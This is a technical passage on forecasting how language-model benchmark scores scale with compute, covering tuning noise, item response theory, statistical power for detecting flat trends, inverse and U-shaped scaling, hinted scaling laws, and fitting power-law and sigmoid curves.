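In the tuning study from the first section, Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law for loss when they tried 4 training configurations per model size, and they found an accurate one only with 256. They chose the configurations at random and checked the fitted curve on models of up to 268 million parameters. How they counted parameters hardly mattered by comparison.

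Small models need a longer search because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random draws, the chance of getting at least one that good is 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. When there are few draws, small models tend to sit further above their best possible loss than large ones, which adds scatter to the curve and makes its slope misleading.

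The expected shortfall after $M$ random draws shrinks roughly as $M^{-2/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the number of settings that matter near the optimum. Four times as many draws cut the shortfall to a half when $\gamma = 4$ and to a sixteenth when $\gamma = 1$. Lourie and colleagues found that $\gamma$ drops towards one as models grow, so small models need the most tuning, but they also take the least compute to train. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to parameters, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

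These results concern loss, and the study did not test whether better tuning makes irregular task curves regular. However, models trained on the same data tend to score alike at equal loss, and Lourie and colleagues found this even across two architectures. A badly tuned model should therefore fall below the trend when scores are plotted against compute, but mostly move along the curve when they are plotted against loss. If scores are scattered against compute but regular against loss, uneven tuning is a likely cause, along with the differences in tokens per parameter covered in the previous section. If loss is also irregular against compute, a forecaster should fix the ladder before drawing any conclusion about the task.

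### Getting more from fewer questions

A plain average treats all questions alike, but some reveal much more about a model than others. Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams for people, gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $z$ and a discrimination $d$. The chance of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d(\theta - z)}}$$

When $d = 1$, a model with ability $\theta = 0$ gets a question with $z = 0$ right 50% of the time and one with $z = 3$ right 5% of the time. Increasing its ability to 0.5 raises these rates to 62% and 8%, so the first question is better at telling the two abilities apart.

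In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) applied this to 6,612 checkpoints from DataDecide and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They estimated the questions' difficulties and discriminations from models trained on five of the 25 corpora. For each remaining model, they picked questions one at a time based on its current ability estimate, stopping at 50 per benchmark. They then converted its estimated ability into a score by averaging $P$ over all the questions, including those the model was not given. Because the formula accounts for difficulty, an unusually hard selection of 50 questions should not lower the estimate.

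Their method replaces right-or-wrong answers with the probability of the correct option, which carries more information. In simulations with 100 questions and the simplest form of the model, two test-takers were enough to recover the questions' difficulties from probabilities, while at least 64 were needed with right-or-wrong answers. This may partly explain why their results were better than those of Madaan and colleagues, who struggled to reduce noise with item response methods.

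Truong and colleagues judged the estimates by how well they ranked training corpora for billion-parameter models. The estimates matched a conventional fit to the probability of the correct option on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, and beat it on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA. The method produced no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where the questions were nearly uniform in difficulty and discrimination, so there was little to gain from choosing among them. Truong and colleagues describe HellaSwag as extremely noisy, but its accuracy varied by only 0.21 points between seeds in Madaan and colleagues' work, so the uniform questions better explain the lack of a useful trend there.

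The method needs responses from earlier models to set the difficulties, so it cannot be used on a new test. It also does not address seed noise. The forecasts depend on ability rising linearly with log compute, so anyone using them to judge a curve's shape should first check that this relationship holds.

### Averaging over tasks

Averaging over tasks similarly reduces noise when the errors on different tasks are independent. If each of $T$ tasks has the same amount of noise, the average has $1/\sqrt{T}$ times as much. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three versions of a 1.6-billion-parameter model differed only in the last 10% of their training data. The standard deviations of their scores on ten individual tasks ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 points. If those errors were independent, the standard deviation of the ten-task average would be 0.16 points. It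 was actually 0.1.

These runs shared most of their training, so they probably understate the noise between full repeats. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs with different initial parameters and data orders had averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

A smooth average can hide groups that scale differently. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* separates them by fitting the ratio of two groups' errors to compute:

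$$G(C) = gC^{\Delta}$$

The constant $g$ sets the initial gap. The gap narrows with compute if $\Delta$ is negative and widens if it is positive. On one of the three training corpora, the loss on MMLU's science and technology questions fell from 2.45 at $10^{18}$ FLOPs to 1.56 at $10^{20}$, while the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to about 1.61. The humanities loss was therefore 29% higher at the start but only 3% higher at the end. An average of the two would also fall smoothly, but it would not show that the humanities loss was improving about one and a half times as fast on a logarithmic scale. For regional varieties of English, some gaps narrowed and others widened, and varieties with more speakers online improved faster.

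A 2-point rise in average accuracy across ten tasks may reflect a small gain on every task or a 20-point jump on one with no change on the others. Averages are useful for forecasting general performance, but determining whether scaling on a particular task is flat, noisy or sigmoidal requires looking at that task's results.

### Comparing the residuals with the noise

Once the noise has a number, it can be compared with the scatter around a fitted curve. Suppose the curve has $k$ fitted constants and there are $m$ models. Let $r_i$ be the residual of model $i$, the gap between its score and the curve, and let $\sigma_i$ be its measured noise on the fixed test. The comparison is

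$$R = \frac{1}{m-k}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the curve is right and noise is the only cause of scatter, $R$ should be close to 1. With 12 models and three fitted constants, $R$ would fall between 0.3 and 2.1 about 95% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors of known size.

A noise estimate based on a few repeated runs is very rough. If it comes from three runs at a single model size, $R$ has to exceed about 19 before noise becomes an implausible explanation at the 5% level. With ten runs, the threshold is 3.2. Pooling three runs at each of four sizes gives a threshold of 3.4, but assumes that the noise is similar at every size. Madaan and colleagues saw it stay fairly constant as scores rose during training, but this is worth checking on short tests or when scores are near the ceiling.

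| Result | What it means | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ near 1, noise small compared with the rise | Predictable scaling over the tested range | Check the curve on a larger model |
| $R$ near 1, noise large compared with the rise | Noisy scaling, with measurement noise as a sufficient cause | Average checkpoints and seeds, or change the score |
| $R$ well above 1, residuals in no clear order | Noisy scaling, with real differences between the models | Look for uneven tuning, mixed data or a missing variable |
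| $R$ well above 1, long runs of residuals on one side | The formula has the wrong shape | Try another curve |
| $R$ well below 1 | Overstated noise or a curve with too many constants | Remove shared question error or simplify the curve |

When $R$ is high on a short test, the choice of questions may have put small bends in the curve. Adding the question term to $\sigma_i$ gives an upper limit on that effect. If this brings $R$ down to about 1, a longer test may straighten the curve. If $R$ remains high, more questions are unlikely to help. The repeated scores are also worth inspecting before they are reduced to a standard deviation, because seeds that split into a high and a low group violate the assumption of bell-shaped errors and may indicate a sudden jump.

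## Deciding whether a flat curve means no trend

Sometimes a score stays flat because more compute does not help with the task. Six other situations look much the same on a plot, and a forecaster has to check for them before concluding that larger models will do no better.

| Cause | What the scores look like | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Models too weak | All at chance | Try a continuous score, or make the task easier in one of the ways described below |
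| Compute range too narrow | Flat over one or two powers of ten | Calculate an interval for the slope, then add smaller or larger models |
| Too much noise | Scatter as large as any plausible rise | Compare the error bars with the smallest rise that would matter |
| Saturated test | All near the ceiling | Look at the raw scores and add harder questions |
| Wrong labels | At or below chance, even for much stronger models | Have people answer a sample of the questions |
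| Groups that cancel | Flat overall, while many single questions change | Score the groups separately |

Running a much stronger published model on the same test quickly narrows the possible causes. If it scores 90%, the task is solvable and most labels are right, so the likely causes are weak models, a narrow range or noise. If it also scores at chance, someone should read the questions to check that they are solvable and correctly labeled.

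Saturation is easy to spot from the raw scores, but a plot with a stretched vertical axis can hide it. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on Modus Tollens, a task about drawing a logical conclusion. When the prompt included an example with its reasoning written out, models of every size scored close to 100%. The ceiling can also be below 100%, because a perfect model scores about 94% if 6% of the labels are wrong.

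Wrong labels, the fault that affected SIQA in the census, flatten a curve gradually. Suppose a fraction $w$ of the labels on a two-option test are reversed. A model whose true accuracy is $a$ then scores

$$a(1-w) + (1-a)w = w + (1-2w)a$$

Reversing a quarter of the labels halves the slope of the scaling curve, and reversing half of them makes the curve flat. To guard against wrong labels, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, had people answer at least 50 questions from each of 11 tasks, and their answers matched the labels 98% to 100% of the time. Even if all 50 answers match, up to about 6% of a task's labels could still be wrong, but that would reduce the slope by only an eighth.

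### How large a trend the data could have missed

Fitting a straight line to the scores gives a slope, in points per tenfold increase in compute. Its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

where $x_i$ is the base-10 logarithm of model $i$'s compute, $\bar{x}$ is the average of these logarithms, and $\sigma$ is the noise in a single score.

An estimated slope counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true slope, so a true slope of 1.96 standard errors would produce a significant estimate only half the time. To produce one 80% of the time, the true slope must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* uses the same multiple for comparing two groups in a trial.

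The next table applies this with $\sigma = 1.5$ points, roughly the scatter among models that guess at random on a test of 1,000 four-option questions. The models in the table are evenly spaced in log compute.

| Models | Range of compute | Standard error of slope | Smallest slope found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10-fold | 1.90 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 10-fold | 1.49 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 100-fold | 0.95 | 2.7 |
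| 5 | 10,000-fold | 0.47 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10,000-fold | 0.37 | 1.0 |

Range matters much more than the number of models. A forecaster limited to a tenfold range would need 118 models to match five models spread over a 10,000-fold range. In the second section's comparison, BoolQ looked trendless among models with a narrow range of losses, but a trend was easier to see among models with a wider range.

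With five models over a tenfold range of compute, a significance test would miss a true slope of 3 points per tenfold increase about two times in three. Yet that slope would raise a score from 25% to 37% over four powers of ten. Finding no significant slope is therefore weak evidence that there is no trend. A 95% confidence interval, the fitted slope plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is more informative because it shows which trends the data rule out.

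Suppose the fitted slope is 0.2 points per tenfold compute. Over the 10,000-fold range, the interval runs from −0.7 to 1.1, so a large steady gain is unlikely. Over the tenfold range, it runs from −3.5 to 3.9, so the data are compatible with almost any slope a forecaster might care about. It helps to choose the smallest slope that would matter before looking at the scores. If the whole interval lies between that value and its negative, the forecaster can reasonably call the curve flat over the tested range.

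These figures assume that repeated runs have given a good estimate of $\sigma$. If the only estimate comes from the scatter of the five scores around the fitted line, the multiplier for the interval rises from 1.96 to 3.18, and the smallest slope detected 80% of the time rises to a little over four standard errors, or about 2 points in the widest five-model design.

Weak designs also produce misleading significant results. With five models over a tenfold range, an estimated slope is significant only if it exceeds 3.7 points in either direction. If the true slope is 1 point, every significant estimate is therefore at least 3.7 times the true slope or has the wrong sign. Skeptric's *Statistical Testing* describes this problem for underpowered studies in general.

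Even a narrow interval covers only the tested range. On the sigmoidal task at the end of the first section, five models trained with between a millionth and a hundredth of the midpoint compute would have scores with a slope of only 0.3 points. With 1.5 points of noise, a test would detect that slope about 9% of the time, even though scores would rise steeply at higher compute.

A curve that bends can also have a fitted slope of zero. Scores of 50, 42, 40, 42 and 50 have no linear trend, but with 1.5 points of noise the residual ratio $R$ from the previous section is about 14, so a flat line is the wrong shape.

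### Scores that fall and recover

Curves with such a dip became well known through the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie and colleagues received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. They tested the tasks on several model families trained with about $10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOPs. Some of these models were private, so contestants could not have used them to select their questions.

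McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes of inverse scaling:

- Larger models rely more on memorized text, even when the prompt tells them to do something else. One task asks for a sentence that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently.
- They imitate errors that are common in human writing, such as faulty logic.
- They solve an easier task that resembles the real one. In NeQA, for instance, the word "not" reverses the question, and models may answer the original version.
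- They pick up a misleading pattern from correctly solved examples in the prompt.

Wei and colleagues then ran the same tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest used about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs of training compute, roughly five times as much as any model in the contest. Performance fell steadily with scale on only four of the 11 tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, which they call U-shaped scaling, and on one it rose throughout. Adding one solved example to the prompt made the four falling curves U-shaped or flat.

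They speculate that small models guess because they can do neither the real task nor the easier distractor. Medium-sized models do the distractor, which takes them below chance, and large models do the real task. If the largest model tested is near the bottom of the U, the trend would look flat or falling. However, the recovery was often incomplete, and on several tasks the largest model did no better than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues also saw the opposite reversal on a task about ignoring instructions hidden in the input, where performance improved and then got worse.

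Inverse scaling still occurs. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) identifies 13 subtasks of image-and-text benchmarks on which larger models do worse in at least three of four model families. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy also falls when models spend more compute reasoning before they answer.

### Groups of questions that cancel

The slope of a test score is the average of the slopes of its questions. If half the questions gain 4 points with each tenfold increase in compute and the other half lose 4, the overall curve is flat even though performance on every question is changing.

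Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argue that this happens on several tasks known for a flat stretch followed by a steep climb. They tested 56 published models on six multiple-choice tasks, including MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian. Their score for a question is

$$-(1 - s_{\text{correct}})^2$$

As in the Brier score, $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the correct option's share of the probability, but unlike the Brier score, this score ignores how the wrong options divide the rest. The takeoff point was chosen by eye, at about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs for MMLU. Each question's score was then averaged over the models below that point, and the questions were sorted by difficulty into equal groups.

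Scores on the hardest questions fell and then recovered, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. These changes roughly offset each other below the takeoff point, so the total score stayed flat. It climbed once scores on the easiest questions began to rise again.

An easy MMLU question asks which of four things is made from cacao seeds. Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters assigned chocolate a probability of 37%, 71% and 32%. A hard question asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the takeoff assigned an average of 18% to the correct answer and 29% to the answer that would be correct without the word "doesn't". Wu and Lo interpret the second answer as a distractor, but another wrong option also got 29%, so the example is not very convincing.

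Sorting the questions can create part of this pattern by itself. Suppose 20 models guess independently on a four-option test, and the questions are then sorted by how many models got them right. By luck alone, average accuracy will be about 43% on the easiest tenth and 9% on the hardest tenth. A new model that also guesses will score about 25% on both groups, which looks like a fall on the easy questions and a recovery on the hard ones. Wu and Lo graded difficulty with the same models whose opposing trends they then plotted, so their result is exposed to this problem. Grading the questions with half of the models and plotting the other half would be a cleaner test.

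Wu and Lo report some evidence that sorting does not fully explain the pattern. The same procedure did not produce it on ARC, HellaSwag or a story comprehension test, all of which show steady improvement. But few models score near chance on those tasks, so luck would have less influence on the sorting.

The pattern also depends on how answers are scored. With plain accuracy, the hardest groups drop below chance and stay near zero without a clear recovery. When Wu and Lo instead scored models by the probability of the correct answer, without dividing by the total probability of all the options, the declines disappeared on arithmetic and the Persian questions, so on those two tasks the cancellation comes from how models divide probability among the options.

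They also used the groups for forecasting, with a method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It fits separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, averages the two and converts the result to accuracy. On MMLU it predicted the later rise, while a sigmoid fitted to the flat accuracies did not. However, the curve for the hard questions is a parabola, so once it fits the fall it must turn upwards. More flexible polynomials gave poor forecasts. I would treat a predicted rise as a reason to test a larger model, but I would not rely on its predicted height or timing.

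Other evidence suggests that questions on which larger models do worse usually cancel out only small gains elsewhere. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, small models beat large ones on 115 problems, averaging 66.1% against 41.5%. These problems made up 7.7% of the total, so they lowered the large models' overall score by only 1.9 points relative to the small models. A drop of that size could hide only a slight improvement.

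Splitting a test into groups of questions makes each group's score noisier than the score on the whole test. If errors on different questions are independent, the score on half the test is 1.4 times as noisy, and the score on a tenth is 3.2 times as noisy. In the five-model, 10,000-fold design above, the smallest slope detected 80% of the time rises from 1.3 points for the whole test to 1.9 for a half and 4.2 for a tenth. A few groups chosen in advance, such as questions with and without a negation, are better than many groups chosen after looking at the scores.

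### Repeated attempts and fine-tuning

When models are too weak, the usual remedy is a continuous score, but Lourie and colleagues note that better scores remove only some of the irregularity. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used a continuous score based on probabilities and still saw a flat stretch followed by a takeoff on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Several methods instead look for signs of the ability itself.

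The most direct method is to sample many answers to each problem. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will almost always score zero on a normal test. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sample answers until $r$ of them pass, and estimate the success rate as $r/K$, where $K$ is the number of attempts. They usually stop at the first or second success, or after about 100,000 attempts if they haven't reached it.

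With this method, the researchers could detect improvement among models with success rates around $10^{-5}$. They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast the performance of a model with 2.4 billion. Their curve has the same form as the exact-match formula in the section on scores, with model size in place of compute. They fitted it to each problem separately and used the loss on the reference answer to help with problems that the small models rarely solved.

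| Task and training data | Actual success rate | Forecast | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed text | 4.279% | 4.402% | 3% |
| Date Understanding, mixed text | 0.346% | 0.352% | 2% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed text | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

The 0.05% error that Hu and colleagues highlight is the smallest of the four. The extrapolation was also short, since the target used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit.

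The estimate $r/K$ is also biased when successes are rare. If a model has a 1% chance of success per attempt and sampling stops at the first success, the estimate $1/K$ averages 4.7%. Stopping at the second success and using $1/(K-1)$ removes the bias, as long as the attempts do not run out first. If 100,000 attempts produce no successes, the success rate is probably below $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

Repeated attempts do not help with multiple choice, because guessing soon produces a correct answer. They do not help with some written tasks either. On three of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. On the other five, performance improved faster than the fitted law allows, so a forecast from small models would have been too low.

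Snell and colleagues instead fine-tune the model on the task. They found that fine-tuned models still show a flat stretch and a rise, but the rise begins at a higher pretraining loss, meaning in weaker models. More fine-tuning examples move it further. They describe accuracy as

$$Q = B + A \max(E(n) - L,\ 0), \qquad E(n) = k(\log n)^{\alpha} + c$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $n$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, $B$ is the floor and $E(n)$ is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. The other constants come from fitting the equation to results from weak models fine-tuned on different amounts of data. Extrapolating $E(n)$ down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which accuracy starts to rise without fine-tuning.

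They fitted the law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks (MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and a grammar test), the predicted takeoff was within 0.1 nats of the true one, and many of the errors were much smaller. Still, 0.1 nats is a loose standard, because by the first section's loss formula it corresponds to about a tenfold difference in compute for a model trained with $10^{22}$ FLOPs.

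When Snell and colleagues left out the stronger checkpoints, the method still worked with models 4.3 times below the takeoff compute on MMLU and 3.9 times below it on GSM8K, but only about two times below it on the other two tasks. They also forecast that Llama 2 would need about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion) to take off on APPS, a hard programming test. Nobody could check this forecast, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

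### Hinted scaling laws

van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier by giving the model part of the answer's reasoning. A hint level $H$ controls how much help it gets, and $H = 0$ is the original test. They compare three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a correct worked solution in the prompt. At $H = 0.3$, the model sees the first 30%.
- Masking shows the whole solution with a random share of its words hidden. At $H = 0.3$, 70% are hidden.
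- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence every token. Before a model chooses a token, it gives each candidate a raw score, called a logit. The method adds $H$ times the teacher's logits to the model's own.

For truncation and masking, the worked solution leaves out the final answer, so the model still has to finish the problem. On GSM8K, the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the correct solution in its prompt.

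Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored near zero without help. More help also acted much like more compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe both effects with one formula, the floored sigmoid:

$$Q(x, H) = \max\left(F,\ b + \frac{A - b}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 x + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}\right)$$

As before, $x$ is the logarithm of compute. $F$ is the floor at which weak models stay until the sigmoid rises above it, $b$ and $A$ are the sigmoid's own lower and upper limits, and the three $\beta$ constants set its slope and position. Raising $H$ by one has the same effect as multiplying compute by $10^{\beta_2/\beta_1}$.

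The table shows why this helps, using invented constants: a 2% floor, $b = 0$, $A = 1$, $\beta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_2 = 6$.

| Compute relative to unhinted midpoint | No hint | $H = 0.5$ | $H = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 2% | 5% | 50% |
| 1/100 | 2% | 27% | 88% |
| 1/10 | 12% | 73% | 98% |
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 100% |

The two smallest models look identical without hints but score very differently with them, so the forecaster can estimate $\beta_1$, the effect of compute, from their hinted scores. Comparing scores across hint levels gives $\beta_2$. The forecaster then sets $H$ to zero to predict a larger model's unhinted score. This works only if compute has the same effect with and without hints, and the forecaster cannot confirm that from the small models' unhinted scores.

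#### The GSM8K forecast

The main test used the Delphi ladder, which has 12 compute budgets from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOPs, with three seeds at every budget except the largest. The largest model scored 25.9% on 256 GSM8K problems, while every model below $10^{22}$ FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%. A law fitted with logit mixing to models of at most $10^{20}$ FLOPs predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points, a thousandfold extrapolation in compute.

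The baseline was a plain sigmoid fitted to the unhinted scores. According to the paper's abstract, its prediction was too low, but according to a figure caption, it was too high. Both are right because they describe different fits. The prediction was 13 points too low when the sigmoid was fitted to models up to $10^{20}$ FLOPs, and still 12 points too low with models up to $10^{22}$. The caption describes a fit to just the three smallest models, the largest of which used about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, 5,600 times less than the target.

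A sigmoid fitted to near-zero scores can forecast too much improvement or too little. Suppose a model trained with $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs scores 0.5%. If a second model trained with $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs scores 0.6%, a sigmoid through the two points forecasts 1% at $10^{23}$ FLOPs. If the second model scores 1.0%, the forecast is 23%, and if it scores 1.5%, the forecast is 76%. On a test with 256 problems, half a percentage point is little more than one problem.

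Even with hinting, the forecasts still needed repeated training runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues refitted the law to nine sets of smaller models, each with a different largest model. The average error was 3.3 points when they averaged the seeds at each budget and 10.2 points with only one seed. The forecasts stabilized once the fit included models with about 0.2% of the target's compute, or $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs.

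The simpler hints were less reliable on this ladder. Under truncation, models below $10^{22}$ FLOPs scored at most 12% even when they saw the whole solution, because they could make little use of it. In extrapolations of more than tenfold, masking alone forecast scores well below the true score, and truncation forecast scores well above it. The average of the two forecasts did well, but it benefited from their errors offsetting each other.

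#### Other models and limits

The researchers also tested truncation and masking on four families of models with further training, using AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. Across these families and Delphi, hinting reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. The average of the two hinted forecasts beat the baseline in 17 of 19 comparisons. In one case, with only two models in the fit, the baseline predicted close to 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points. However, an error of 21 points is easy to improve on, because the baseline had almost no information to use.

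A useful hint has to separate models whose ordinary scores are equal, not just make the test easier. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues simply gave the model credit for a correct answer with probability $H$. All models that score zero without help then get the same hinted score, so the extra data contain no new information, and the forecasts failed. With their actual hints, one attempt per problem ranked seven models that all scored below 1% on AIME about as accurately as five attempts without hints.

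Logit mixing can rank models in the wrong order. Among the Qwen2.5 models, smaller ones sometimes scored higher than larger ones at the same hint level. The smaller models' logits favored their top tokens less strongly, so the teacher's logits more often determined the result. When the teacher and the model had different top tokens, the teacher's token ranked first after mixing 51% of the time for the smallest model and 37% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely fixed the ordering, but the researchers chose this remedy after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME.

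The next table compares the three ways of finding a signal below the floor.

| Method | What it requires | Extrapolation in compute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Automatic grading and up to 100,000 attempts per problem | About 2.6-fold | Unsuitable for multiple choice |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples, access to the model's parameters and many extra runs | 1.9-fold to 4.3-fold | Predicts where the rise starts, not how high it goes |
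| Hints | A correct worked solution for every problem; logit mixing also needs a teacher with the same tokenizer | 1,000-fold on one ladder | Little evidence from other ladders |

Hinting has the best results so far, but Delphi was the only one of the five model families built as a scaling ladder, and all three tests used written answers. The researchers also left out of their main results any family in which every model scored zero without hints. That was sensible because forecasting zero is trivial in that case, but it means the reported errors are little help in estimating how often the method would predict a rise that never comes. A test that measures this is the most important one missing for deciding whether a flat curve will stay flat. Until someone runs it, a hinted forecast of a rise is a good reason to train one more model of intermediate size before training the large one.

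## Fitting power laws and sigmoids to a rising curve

Once scores are clearly above chance, a forecaster can fit a curve to them and extend it. Suppose one model has a chance-corrected accuracy of 5%, and another trained with ten times the compute has 20%. Each of the four formulas below has two constants and passes exactly through both points, but their forecasts differ widely.

| Formula | At 10 times the larger model's compute | At 100 times |
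|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log compute | 35% | 50% |
| Power law in −log accuracy | 42% | 63% |
| Logistic curve from 0 to 1 | 54% | 85% |
| Power law in accuracy | 80% | 320% |

### The candidate formulas

Let $Q$ now stand for accuracy after the correction for chance, and let $x = \log_{10} C$ as before. The simplest candidate is a straight line:

$$Q = c + mx$$

The constant $m$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, and $c$ sets the height of the line. The line has no floor or ceiling, so it must fail eventually, but over a short range it fits almost any smooth curve.

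A power law in the logarithm of accuracy also has two constants:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here $A$ sets how much compute the task needs, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the score improves. Each tenfold increase in compute divides $-\ln Q$ by $10^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, this roughly halves $-\ln Q$, so a score of 20% rises to 45% after one tenfold increase and 67% after two. The score stays between 0 and 1 without any extra constants. The exact-match formula from the section on scores also has this form, with $A$ proportional to the length of the answer.

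A logistic curve with a floor and a ceiling has four constants:

$$Q = F + \frac{U - F}{1 + e^{-s(x - x_0)}}$$

Here $F$ is the floor, $U$ the ceiling, $x_0$ the midpoint and $s$ the steepness. Fixing the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 1 leaves two constants to fit, as in the table above.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues proposed a more flexible formula, the broken power law, in 2023. With one break it has six constants:

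$$Q = a + b\,C^{-c_0}\left(1 + (C/d)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

The constant $a$ is a fixed level, and $b$ scales the distance between the score and that level. On logarithmic axes, this distance follows a straight line of slope $-c_0$ at low compute and another of slope $-(c_0 + c_1)$ at high compute. The lines meet at compute $d$, and $f$ sets how gradually the curve passes from one to the other. Each additional break adds three constants.

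### When a power law is also a sigmoid

The power law in $-\ln Q$ is S-shaped when plotted against log compute. Writing $u = \ln C$ turns it into

$$Q = \exp\left(-A e^{-\alpha u}\right)$$

which is the Gompertz curve, named after a nineteenth-century actuary. Its slope is

$$\frac{dQ}{du} = \alpha A e^{-\alpha u} Q = -\alpha Q \ln Q$$

The product $-Q \ln Q$ is largest at $Q = 1/e$, so the curve is steepest at a score of about 37%. A logistic curve from 0 to 1 has a slope proportional to $Q(1-Q)$, so it is steepest at 50%. On a four-option test, these points are raw scores of 53% and 63%.

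The same Gompertz curve looks different on other axes. Plotting $\ln(-\ln Q)$ against $\ln C$ gives a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. On a linear compute axis, the curve mostly shows diminishing returns, because it bends upwards only while $Q$ is below $e^{-(1 + 1/\alpha)}$, which is 5% for $\alpha = 0.5$. One researcher can therefore call a task's scaling a power law while another calls it a sigmoid, and both can be right, so any claim about the shape of a curve has to name both axes.

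The Gompertz and logistic curves are still different curves. The next table compares two that pass through 50% with the same slope.

| Compute relative to the 50% point | Gompertz | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| 1/10 | 5.3% | 11.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 84.9% | 88.1% |
| 100 | 96.2% | 98.2% |

The Gompertz curve rises from the floor more abruptly than the logistic curve and approaches the ceiling more slowly. The two differ most in the lower half, where measurement noise is also large relative to the score.

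### Forecasts on twelve benchmarks

Krajewski and colleagues ran the largest test of the power law in $-\ln Q$, with 130 training experiments covering 48 compute budgets and five ratios of tokens to parameters. The models had up to 17 billion parameters and trained on up to 350 billion tokens. The training text was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% worked mathematics. They rejected a plain power law in accuracy because it can bend only one way, and the curves they had measured were S-shaped.

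For the main test, they kept the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the formula to runs with $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The table gives the average errors on those larger runs, in percentage points, for the formula and for a broken power law with one break.

| Benchmark | Power law in −log accuracy | Broken power law |
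|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.86 | 5.55 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.68 | 1.55 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| PIQA | 1.51 | 0.87 |
| HellaSwag | 2.98 | 1.73 |
| WinoGrande | 1.19 | 3.63 |
| WebQS (factual questions) | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| TriviaQA | 2.59 | 4.24 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 2.58 | 0.43 |
| GSM8K | 5.59 | 8.07 |
| HumanEval | 1.71 | 2.93 |
| LBPP (Python problems) | 1.54 | 0.66 |
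| Average | 2.03 | 2.54 |

The simpler formula has the lower average error, but each formula is more accurate on six benchmarks, and their median errors are almost the same (1.7 and 1.6 points). The broken law has a higher average error because its bad forecasts miss by more.

An error in points is also hard to interpret without knowing how much accuracy rose. In the broken law's final fit to all the runs, accuracy rises from about 75% at $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs to 81% at the largest run on ARC-Easy, and from about 40% to 71% on GSM8K. Forecasting no improvement would have given an average error of roughly 4 points on ARC-Easy and more than 15 on GSM8K. Compared with that baseline, the GSM8K forecast is one of the better ones despite having the largest error, while the broken law's ARC-Easy forecast is worse than assuming no change.

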